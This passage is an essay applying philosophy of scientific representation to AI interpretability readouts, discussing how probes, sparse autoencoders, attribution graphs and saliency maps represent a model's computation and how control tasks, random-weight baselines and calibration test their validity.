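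The random probe also differs from a fuel gauge. A gauge's maker starts with something that responds to fuel and gives it the function of showing the fuel level. The random probe has the function of showing deception only because of its heading, much as the pin has its function only because of the dispatcher's decision, though the dispatcher at least tries to keep the pin in the right place. To make a real gauge for deception, the company needs a probe whose scores depend on deception, and it can't get one by rewriting the heading. The heading still helps the company decide whether to keep the random probe, because it makes the 450 firings on prompts that weren't deceptive false alarms rather than just outputs, and that gives the company a reason to delete the file.

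## Representation by use

The company's random probe got its content from a heading that someone typed above its scores. Some philosophers of science think every scientific representation depends on people in this way. On their view, nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to represent something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling across sand leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, because it has never seen him and didn't intend to draw anyone. A passer-by might see the trail as a picture of Churchill, but the likeness alone doesn't make it one.

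### Placing a target on a scale

Bas van Fraassen's main principle in *Scientific Representation* (2008) is that things represent only when people have "used, made, or taken" them to represent something as being a certain way. In a review of the book, Barrett (2009) explains that van Fraassen treats representation as a relation between an artifact, its target and a user.

Van Fraassen counts the results of measurements as representations. On his account, the result of a successful measurement locates the object measured in a "logical space", a range of possible states that a theory provides. For a gas, this space might have dimensions for pressure, volume and temperature. The mercury in a thermometer would rise to the same height without any theory, but it can locate the gas in this space only for people who already think of the gas as having a temperature.

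The invented truth probe scores how the target model treats a statement on a scale from 0 to 1, which the probe's makers read as running from "treats as false" to "treats as true". The scale has no value for a model that has no view about the statement. The probe will still produce a score in that case, perhaps 0.82, because its arithmetic works on any activation. Better weights could correct a high score for a statement that the model rejects, but when the model has no view, any score they produce would be wrong.

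### Lanterns and salt shakers

Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, argue that it takes very little to make something a scientific representation. They think most representations derive their status from a small set of more basic ones, usually mental states. They call this position General Griceanism because it generalizes Grice's account, which explains what speakers mean by appeal to what they intend.

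Callender and Cohen take an example from the American Revolution. Paul Revere and Joseph Warren agreed on a code in which one lantern in a Boston belfry meant the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. Warren could then hang two lanterns, intending to make Revere believe the British were coming by sea. In Callender and Cohen's view, the difficult problem is explaining how thoughts represent, while people can create other representations simply by stipulating them. A salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone at the dinner table says it does.

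A safety team could similarly agree that a red lamp means "the model believes the user is lying", and connect the lamp to a probe. But Warren also had to find out which route the British were taking before he gave the signal, and the lamp relies on the probe to detect whether the model has that belief.

Critics doubt that stipulation is enough. Boesch (2017), in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation*, argues that a scientific community has to license a representation through its practices. On this view, an engineer who labels an autoencoder unit "deception" in a private notebook hasn't yet produced a scientific representation of deception. Ruyant (2021), in *True Griceanism*, replies that such criticisms would not apply to Callender and Cohen's approach if it followed Grice's actual strategy more closely.

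A more serious complaint is that nobody can learn about Madagascar by studying the salt shaker. Scientists study models to draw conclusions about something else, which philosophers call surrogative reasoning. Callender and Cohen answer that usefulness is a practical matter and doesn't affect whether one thing represents another. They may be right about the word "represents", but researchers who train autoencoders want to learn about a target model, so they also need to know how a readout could support conclusions about that model.

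### From a ship model to a feature label

In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg propose the DEKI account, named for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They introduce it with a shipbuilder who tows a 1:100 scale model of an ocean liner through a tank to find out how powerful the liner's engine must be.

Suppose the liner has to travel at 10 meters per second. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude found that a ship and its model make the same pattern of waves if the ratio of their speeds is the square root of the ratio of their lengths. The builder therefore tows the model at 1 meter per second. Suppose the water resists it with a force of 1.5 newtons, and Froude's formula for friction accounts for 1 newton of this. The remaining 0.5 newtons come from making waves. To convert this figure, the builder multiplies it by the ratio of the water the two hulls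 displace, which is 100³, or a million:

0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 newtons

The builder then calculates the liner's friction with the friction formula and adds it. Multiplying the model's wave resistance by its scale of 100 would have given only 50 newtons.

The DEKI account divides this reasoning into four parts. These parts also apply to the dashboard that shows a value of 4.2 for a sparse autoencoder's unit 512, labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

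A representation denotes its target, as a name picks out a person. The wooden model denotes the liner, and its tip denotes the liner's bow. On the dashboard, the value 4.2 denotes one activation of the target model, which the display identifies by layer and token.

An object exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. In a paint shop, a blue swatch exemplifies its color but not its rectangular shape, though a teacher could use the same swatch to exemplify its shape. The dashboard exemplifies the strength of unit 512, but not the unit's number or the color of the bar that shows the strength.

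Objects can also exemplify properties they have only under an interpretation. The economists Phillips and Newlyn built a machine in which water flowing through pipes stood for money flowing through an economy. A rule paired each quantity of water with a sum of money. Similarly, the number 4.2 in a computer's memory represents a feature's strength only when someone interprets it that way.

Keying-up converts the exemplified properties into properties that the target might have. Froude's equation is part of the key for the ship model. The London Tube map's key pairs red with the Central line, so red identifies the line rather than the color of its tunnels. A feature's label similarly converts "unit 512 is active" into a claim about the Golden Gate Bridge.

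But the label is only part of the key, because it doesn't specify what the target model is doing with the Golden Gate Bridge. Readers could take it to mean that the text mentions the bridge, that the model is representing it, or that the model is about to name it. Suppose a prompt asks for San Francisco's most famous landmark, and unit 512 becomes active at the question mark. The text hasn't mentioned the bridge, but the model may be representing it or about to name it.

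The key also has to convert the number. Suppose the highest value in testing was 5 for unit 512 and 60 for unit 90. A value of 4.2 is 84 percent of unit 512's maximum but only 7 percent of unit 90's. A key that converted every value above 4 into "strongly present" would treat these two cases alike. Nguyen and Frigg say that philosophy can show only that a representation needs a key, and that its users have to supply the key. If a dashboard shows only the label and the value, each reader has to supply the rest of the key, and readers may do so differently.

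Imputation is the step in which someone ascribes the converted property to the target. Nguyen and Frigg sometimes write that a model imputes properties, which they explain is shorthand for its user doing so. So a researcher, not the autoencoder, claims that the target model is representing the Golden Gate Bridge. If nobody ever uses a logged value to make such a claim, the value is still a trace of the activation, but on the DEKI account it doesn't represent the activation as having anything to do with a bridge.

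### A barrel in the towing tank

If a thing represents whatever people use it to represent, it seems that almost anything could represent almost anything. Nguyen and Frigg can accept this because they separate representing a target from representing it accurately. They imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans or measurements and uses an empty barrel as a model of a ship. When the builder sees the ship, the barrel turns out to be a bad model because it has the wrong shape. But it must have represented the ship to be a bad model of it.

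Callender and Cohen distinguish what makes something a representation from what makes it correct. This distinction is useful for auditing feature labels. Suppose a researcher labels a unit "deception", but the unit becomes active at every comma. A colleague can object that the label is false. If inaccurate labels didn't represent anything, the colleague could only object that the label was meaningless.

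Khalifa, Millson and Risjord defend a stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls thoroughgoing inferentialism. They hold that a model scientifically represents a target only if people can use it to draw scientifically justified conclusions that answer questions about the target. Among other things, researchers must have interpreted the model's parts appropriately and must know nothing else that undermines the conclusion. On this view, the "deception" label might not be a scientific representation.

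The stricter view has the advantage of making justification part of the definition of representation. Millson and Risjord object that the DEKI account can't separate justified conclusions from unjustified ones. Their objection is a good reason to demand evidence for a label, especially since autoencoders can produce plausible features even from networks with random weights. But researchers can demand that evidence and still accept that a poorly supported label represents something, because they need to know what a label means before they can look for evidence that it is true.

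### Raw scores and published claims

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about scientific data. Sabina Leonelli defends a relational view, on which marks become data when someone treats them as potential evidence. On this view, a probe score that engineers log in case of an accident would count as data even before anyone reads it, but the same score in a temporary file that the software deletes within a second probably wouldn't.

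Treating something as evidence is different from using it to represent. A detective can keep a cast of a footprint as evidence without using it to represent the thief. Van Fraassen counts measurement outcomes as representations, which Leonelli's view does not require. Whether a particular score is a representation seems to depend on how researchers use it. If they only check whether high scores tend to accompany certain replies from a chatbot, they are using the scores as evidence, regardless of the heading above them. If they read 0.82 as the model's degree of confidence in a statement, they are also using the score to represent the model.

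In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguish data from phenomena. Scientists use data to detect phenomena, which are the facts that theories explain. Their example of a phenomenon is the melting point of lead. The data are repeated thermometer readings, which differ slightly, so scientists average them and report a result such as 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees Celsius. A theory of molecular structure might explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but it couldn't explain each reading, which also depends on the purity of the sample, how the thermometer works and when the observer notices the lead melting.

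A probe score is like one of the readings, and a published claim about what the model believes is like the statement of the melting point. The invented probe always gives the same score for the same activation, so the researchers must change something, such as the wording of the statement, to get a range of readings. Suppose five ways of saying that goldfish forget everything after three seconds score 0.82, 0.74, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.86. The mean is 0.81, although none of the wordings scored 0.81, and the standard error is about 0.02. The researchers might then publish the claim that the target model treats this myth as true. The claim is about how the model treats the myth in general, so a single score of 0.3 for an odd wording wouldn't refute it.

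A small standard error doesn't show that the claim is true. The method for lead assumes that there is no systematic error and that small disturbances are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. If the probe responds to how often people repeat a statement, all five wordings of a popular myth may score too high, and averaging the scores would reduce the standard error without removing that bias.

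Van Fraassen might reply that researchers can compare a theory only with the phenomena as they have represented them. For a person using a theory, he argues, asking whether it fits the phenomena is no different from asking whether it fits that person's representation of them. Barrett objects that people know that others, and they themselves, have misrepresented phenomena in the past, so they have reason to think that their current representation may be wrong too. Similarly, even if a theory of the model's beliefs fit every probe score perfectly, interpretability researchers would still have good reason to ask whether the probe detects beliefs.

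### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Attribution graphs are the clearest example of readouts that people build to represent a target model. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the prompt about Dallas, an arrow leads from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas". The "Texas" features combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer, "Austin".

The researchers drew the graph from a replacement model, which serves roughly the same purpose as the model ship. It keeps the target model's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, but replaces the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. The researchers trained features to produce nearly the same outputs as the replaced parts, with only a few features active at once. For each prompt, they also copy the target model's attention patterns and add error terms, which correct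 any differences between the features' outputs and the originals. The replacement model then gives exactly the same answer as the target model on that prompt.

People also make many of the later choices, such as leaving out weak connections, grouping similar features and giving each group a label such as "Texas". In DEKI terms, the groups denote parts of the target model's computation, the arrows exemplify influence, and the labels belong to the key. The researchers impute two steps to the target model: placing Dallas in Texas, then finding the capital of Texas.

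The target model might have reached "Austin" without these steps. Dallas and Austin often appear together in writing about Texas, so the model could have learned to go directly from one to the other. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the target model itself and activated "California" features in their place, while the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento".

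A direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain that answer. The swap supports the claim that the target model uses something like the state's identity to find the capital, and this evidence doesn't depend on the replacement model's behavior. The swap also supports the direction of an arrow in the graph, since changing the state changed the answer.

But the swap tests only part of the graph. The researchers used directions that the replacement model had learned, and a different replacement model might have divided the same activity into other features. A successful swap also doesn't show that the strength of each arrow is right, or explain the attention patterns that the researchers copied. The error terms stand for parts of the computation that the features didn't capture. The swap doesn't confirm the exact wording of the label either, because the intervention would still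 have produced "Sacramento" if someone had called the same features "Texan culture".

The graph may represent the target model even though its features don't correspond one-to-one with the target model's parts. Some theories of representation require this sort of match, but Nguyen and Frigg argue against the requirement using the Ising model, which physicists use to study phase transitions, such as a metal becoming magnetic. In this use the model has infinitely many sites, while a bar of metal has a finite number of atoms, so no one-to-one match is possible. Physicists still learn a lot about metals from the model because they know which of its properties to convert and which to ignore.

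### Explanations as idealized models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses similar examples from science to defend explanations that come from a second, simpler model. One such method, LIME, approximates an AI system with a linear equation that is meant to hold only near a particular case. For example, if a system computes x², the equation y = 6x − 9 approximates it well near x = 3. At x = 3.1 the equation gives 9.6 and the system gives 9.61, but at x = 10 the equation gives 51 instead of 100.

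Critics object that such methods produce rationalizations rather than explanations, because the simpler model uses a different algorithm from the original and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and answers that scientists routinely gain understanding from idealized models, which misrepresent their targets by design. An explanation of an AI system can therefore provide understanding without matching all of the system's predictions or using a similar algorithm.

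This is a good defense of LIME when people use it to find which parts of an input mattered most. It is a weaker defense of attribution graphs, because researchers use them to make claims about the steps inside the target model. They can leave out weak connections as an idealization, just as an astronomer can treat the sun as a perfect sphere. But if the target model never used the state to find the capital, the "Texas" step would be a mistake about the computation the graph is supposed to explain.

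Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, uses the term "toy surrogate models" for simple models, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, that researchers train to imitate a complex system's outputs across its whole range. Their purpose is to help people without technical training understand what the system does. They represent other models, whereas toy models in science usually represent something in the world.

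Páez doesn't think that similarity or shared structure could explain how toy surrogates represent. He favors a theory on which representation also depends on the users and their goals, so a good surrogate helps them use the original system and draw conclusions about it. He also objects that even the hottest region of a heatmap over a chest X-ray can contain both useful and useless information, and that the map doesn't show what about the region mattered. The DEKI account would describe this as a missing key. Doctors have to interpret the region themselves, and may find in it what they already believed.

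Páez states explicitly that the surrogates match the relation between a system's inputs and outputs but contain no information about the algorithm that connects them. Decision trees are very sensitive to small changes in their training data, and a change near the top affects everything below it. Two trees might therefore imitate a system for predicting diabetes equally well, even though one tests age first and the other tests weight first. A doctor could use either tree to anticipate the system's predictions, but would have no reason to conclude from the first that the system uses age before weight.

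## How a probe's design changes what its output is a sign of

A probe's score depends partly on how researchers build the probe. They choose the labels, the size of the probe and the inputs they run through the target model. They also choose what to compare the score with and whether to follow it up with an intervention. Each choice can change what a high score is evidence of, even if they report the score under the same heading.

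### Labels

In the board game Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color. Researchers trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. To find out whether it keeps track of the board, they trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activations.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares results for two sets of labels. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum as the invented truth probe does, were right about 74 percent of the time when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", and 99 percent of the time when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

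Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between these labels. If "mine" is +1 and "theirs" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then the product of the two numbers gives the disc's color, with +1 for black. A linear probe can't multiply its inputs together, so it may do badly on colors even if the activation contains both numbers. The 74 percent is evidence of how the model stores the board, and doesn't show that the model lacks information about a quarter of the squares.

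### Capacity and control tasks

The Othello probe was too simple to find colors, whereas a very complex probe may find information that the probe itself supplies. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, points out that a clever enough rule can find the prime numbers in an endless row of zeros by picking out the prime-numbered positions, but the information about primes is in the rule. Similarly, a mind-reader who knew German could find a pattern that occurs in someone's brain whenever they see a German verb, even if that person can't tell German verbs from nouns.

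Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they set up a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the same 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and calculated its selectivity:

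selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

ELMo can't contain the random tags, because its training didn't involve them. The probe can learn from the activation only that the word is "dog", so the tag "preposition" has to come from the probe's weights. The 92.8 percent therefore shows that the probe with 1,000 units has room to memorize a tag for nearly every word. It may have done the same with the real tags, since many words have one usual part of speech. In that case, its 97.3 percent is a sign of which word ELMo was processing and of what the probe remembered from its training examples, and is little evidence of whether ELMo distinguishes nouns from verbs.

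Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

Later researchers criticized the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags must be due to the probe alone. It describes a method that scored 74.48 percent on random tags, although other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. The ELMo results already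 gave some reason to doubt the assumption, because the same kind of probe memorized tags more easily from one layer than from the other. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says, more cautiously, that researchers can't tell what the probe has used when selectivity is low.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, so that position is the only remaining predictor of the labels.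 All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so their scores must depend on something besides position.

### Networks with random weights

Even a highly selective probe may not be detecting anything the target model learned. A network with random weights also produces different activations for different words, and a probe can use those differences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 independent tests and a 5 percent threshold, about 50 should appear significant by chance.

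The paper reports a similar result for a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it won't help when a probe does far better than chance but no better than it would on a random network. Researchers can detect this by running the same analysis on random networks. If trained weights made no difference, a probe would have a 1/21 chance, or just under 5 percent, of scoring higher on the trained network than on all of 20 random ones.

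The random copy's activations may well carry information about sentiment, since they carry information about words such as "dreadful". But concluding that the network computes sentiment would be a mistake. The paper classifies this mistake as a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already tested heatmaps by replacing an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. The heatmap from Guided BackProp hardly changed, even when all the weights were random, while plain gradients gave a very different map. The maps that changed least looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a network. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some heatmaps still highlighted plausible parts of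 the image.

If a heatmap stays the same whatever the weights are, it is equally probable with trained and random ones:

P(heatmap | trained weights) = P(heatmap | random weights)

By Scarantino and Piccinini's standard, such a heatmap carries no natural information about what the network learned, because that learning is stored in the weights. It is still a natural sign of where the photograph has edges.

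A heatmap's values can also change without changing the picture. Some methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0 and 9, and the trained network's gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0, 0 and 0.9. If random weights produce gradients of −0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, the products are 0, 0 and −1.8. Software that takes absolute values and divides by the largest will draw the same picture for both networks. Adebayo and colleagues found that the outline of a bird remained in such maps after they randomized several blocks of the network, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

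The result of a randomization test also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each image contained more than one object, and only one determined the correct label. Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. So Guided BackProp may be useless for showing what a network learned from pictures of single birds but still help identify which of two objects matters.

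Sparse autoencoders can produce convincing features from networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. They tested each feature's label by having another language model use it to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, but they were near chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector as input.

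The labels for features from random networks can be accurate. "Bridge" is a fair label for a feature that responds reliably to the word "bridge", but the feature's value is a sign that the word occurred, not of anything the network learned about bridges. Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores did not show by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, whereas features from random networks usually kept responding to one token or a few.

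Researchers can also randomize parts of the autoencoder while leaving the target model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some parts at random values and, in one version, kept the feature directions close to random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when their features were used to edit the model's behavior. The results show that good scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the target model's own features. They don't show that learning is unnecessary, because the rest of each restricted autoencoder could still learn.

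Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common.

### A floor and a ceiling for the score

A probe may also succeed because the answer is obvious from the input. Garg proposes comparing its score with two reference points. The floor is how well someone could predict the property from a simple description of the input, such as which short sequences of letters it contains. The ceiling is how well someone could predict it from the whole input. The target model computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about the property than the input does. Garg calls the distance between floor and ceiling the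 headroom, and calculates the share of it that the probe recovers:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For numerical properties, the score is R², the share of the variation that the probe's predictions account for. A score of 0.6 can mean very different things:

- With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25.
- With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.65, it is (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.65 − 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

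The simple description could account for most of the score in the first case but little of it in the second, where the activations also contain nearly all the input's information about the property.

Garg calculated floors for several published probes, including truth probes from 2023. Some of the truth probes' training statements compare the size of two numbers. The wording alone predicts whether these statements are true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on them is little evidence of anything beyond the wording. When wording learned from the number comparisons is used to judge Spanish-English translations, the floor falls to 0.49, about chance. Probes trained on the number comparisons still reached 0.97 on the translations, which is about 94 percent of the headroom if the ceiling is 1. A high score was therefore much better evidence of something beyond the wording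 when the probe was tested on a different subject from the one it learned on.

Other probes predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. They scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a program that used only the words of the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations came from role-play intended to reveal these traits. As Garg says, the scores neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents the traits.

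### Which inputs the researchers sample

A probe's score can fall when researchers change the inputs, even if the target model's activations capture as much of the available information as before. To show this, Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, as medical researchers do in a meta-analysis. Each study reports an estimate of an effect and the variance due to sampling, σ². The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance τ² that the network never sees and has to infer from how widely the estimates scatter. The best weight for a study is:

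1 / (σ² + τ²)

The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. Suppose two studies report variances (σ²) of 0.1 and 0.4. If τ² is 0, their weights are 10 and 2.5, which add up to 12.5. If τ² is 0.5, the weights are about 1.67 and 1.11, which add up to 2.78. The total therefore depends on τ² as well as the reported variances. Predicting it from the variances alone gives a floor for the probe's performance, and predicting it from the variances and the estimates together gives a ceiling.

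Garg then tested the largest network on data in which sampling accounted for more of the variance:

| Data | Score | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| More sampling variance | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

No method could predict the weights as well from the new data as from the original data, and the probe recovered about the same share of what could be predicted from each. The drop from 0.64 to 0.40 is therefore not good evidence that the network represents the weights less well on the new data.

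Headroom can shrink because the input reveals less about the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling, or because the property depends less on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor. The first reason accounts for most of the change here. If the two studies had σ² of 2 and 4, changing τ² from 0 to 0.5 would only reduce the total weight from 0.75 to about 0.62.

Garg could calculate the exact floor and ceiling because the data were artificial. With real data, researchers have to estimate them, and underestimating either makes the share of headroom too high.

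Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, argues that a reading is a measurement only if researchers declare the population of inputs it applies to. Wilam reads neurons without training a probe. In one example, Wilam measures how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes code, respond to "for" loops in Python. A generator produces prompts that contain such loops, draws other details, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in a large collection of Python files, and logs every choice. A comparison set uses the word "for" outside such loops, for example in a comment. Subtracting the response to this set removes what the word alone contributes.

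In simplified form, Wilam's reading for one neuron is:

(average response to loops − average response to comparison prompts) / the neuron's spread on ordinary code

Suppose a neuron's average response is 1.1 for loops and 0.7 for the comparison prompts, and its responses to ordinary code have a standard deviation of 0.2. Its reading is then 2. A neuron with the same averages and a standard deviation of 10 has a reading of 0.04.

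The readings for all 147,456 neurons form the profile of the loop. To find out how much a profile changes by chance, Wilam draws the prompts twice and measures the distance between the two results:

distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

The median cosine similarity between two draws was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17. This distance is the noise unit. If the profiles of two constructs had a cosine similarity of 0.75, they would be about 0.71 apart, or 4.2 noise units. A researcher could then be fairly confident that the difference didn't come from the choice of variable names.

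Changing the mixture of code in the prompts moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units. Two researchers who sampled different kinds of code could therefore get noticeably different profiles and both be right about the code they sampled. Unless they stated which population of code they sampled from, their results would seem to contradict each other.

The method has weaknesses, most of which Wilam measures. The two draws use the same basic examples of each construct, so the noise unit leaves out some of the variation. The comparison prompts for loops also contain a different mix of surrounding statements from the loop prompts, so the uncorrected profile is partly a sign of those statements. Correcting for this difference moved the profile by 2.95 noise units.

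### When an intervention follows

An activation can carry information about a property that the target model never uses. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) calls a feature a candidate if it correlates with a concept, and counts it as a finding only if intervening on it changes the model's behavior as predicted. Swapping "Texas" for "California" features was a test of this kind.

Munigety studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and used an autoencoder to find features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7 logits, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature. But after Munigety removed fifteen such features at once, the model still chose the right name on 98 percent of prompts. The features that distinguished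 names most sharply also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56, so in this model at least, how sharply a feature distinguished names was a poor guide to how much it affected the answer.

Interventions that have little effect are hard to interpret, because the model might not use the feature or might have another way of getting the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the second case overdetermination and considers it a major reason researchers can find several incompatible explanations of the same behavior.

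An intervention with a large effect also needs a baseline. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an experiment in which shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a "harmfulness" direction flipped 23 percent of its replies between compliance and refusal. A later control compared this direction with 20 random ones, using shifts of the same size. This time the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while some random directions flipped well over half of the borderline ones. A flipped reply was a sign that the shift had disturbed the model, but not that it had changed how the model represented the request. Wilam included such a comparison from the start. Switching off the neurons that the profile picked out harmed the trained model's predictions more than switching off the same number of random neurons for 14 of 16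 constructs.

### Six instruments that failed without an error message

Reblitz-Richardson documents six failures from a research program on how language models refuse harmful requests. Each failure produced a plausible number or worry. Several concern the "decision token", a position at the end of the prompt where the researchers measured whether the model was about to refuse.

| What the result suggested | What was wrong | What exposed it |
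|---|---|---|
| Moral content is absent from OLMo-3's activations at the decision token | The test couldn't detect moral content there | Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below a random baseline of 0.557 |
| One extreme number in Llama 3.1's activations distorts every measurement | It affects the words of the request but not the decision token | A separate check of the decision token |
| Moral directions in Qwen2.5 are no different from random ones | One number accounts for 59 percent of the variation, so nearly all the random directions line up with it | The random baseline was 0.92, close to the maximum of 1 |
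| A breakdown of OLMo-3's refusal signal accounts for all of it | The calculation omitted a normalization step | The parts added up to 3.05 times the total |
| Reasoning can push GPT-OSS-20B toward refusal but not away from it | The test for movement away used only requests that the model already refused firmly | In a later test, a stronger prompt reversed 6 of 10 refusals |
| Llama 3.1's refusals are harder to reverse than OLMo-3's | The measurement came after Llama had settled on its answer | At an earlier layer, the difference between the models fell from 1.03 to 0.26 |

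The test for moral content failed because the activations at the decision token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. In that space, a random direction has a typical projection of about √(3/15), or 0.45, onto any three-dimensional subspace, compared with about 0.03 in 4,000 dimensions. The known moral directions were a positive control. Because the test did not detect them, its failure to detect moral content elsewhere is no evidence that the content is absent.

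The parts of the refusal signal first added up to 3.05 times the total, but the breakdown passed its original check because the check required only that they add up to at least 0.90 of the total. After Reblitz-Richardson included the missing normalization step, they added up to 0.9999 of it. The faulty figure still depended systematically on the model's activations, as the correct one does. It was wrong only as a measure of how much of the signal the parts accounted for.

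Reblitz-Richardson showed each failure on only one or two of four models, all within a single research program. No one yet knows how often other researchers' instruments fail in these ways.

### What calibration changes

Calibration can make a readout a better natural sign, but it can also change what the readout represents. For example, moving a thermometer out of direct sunlight makes it a better sign of the air temperature. Repainting the numbers beside the tube to match a more accurate thermometer doesn't move the mercury, but it changes which temperature the reading represents.

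Some methods for calibrating readouts change what the output is a natural sign of. Retraining a probe with fewer hidden units changes how its score depends on the activation, and so does subtracting a neuron's response to the word "for" outside a loop. Researchers hope that the new output is a sign of something closer to what they want to know.

Garg's formula changes the scale on which a score is reported. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, a score of 0.6 always becomes 0.25, and anyone who knows the floor and ceiling can convert it back. The rescaled number is no better as evidence than the three numbers used to compute it, but it is easier to interpret because 0 and 1 now have stated meanings. On the DEKI account, Garg has supplied part of the key by stating those meanings.

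A clearer key also makes new errors possible. Suppose the researchers overlooked a simple clue in the text, and the true floor is 0.58 rather than 0.5. The correct share of headroom is then (0.6 − 0.58) / (0.9 − 0.58), or about 6 percent. A report that the probe recovered 25 percent of the headroom is false, although the raw score and the target model's activations are unchanged.

Control tasks and random networks help researchers find out how strong a sign the probe's output is, without changing the output or its scale.

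Interpretability researchers rarely have a known case to check a readout against, as a thermometer's maker has with melting ice. Korznikov and colleagues could count the features their autoencoders missed because they had made the features themselves, but nobody has a list of statements that a large language model certainly believes. Researchers can get closer by training a trait into a model, as they did for the auditing game, and checking whether a readout detects it. Even then, a deliberately trained trait may be easier to detect in the model's activations than one the model acquired without anyone noticing.

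## How verbalizers turn activations into English

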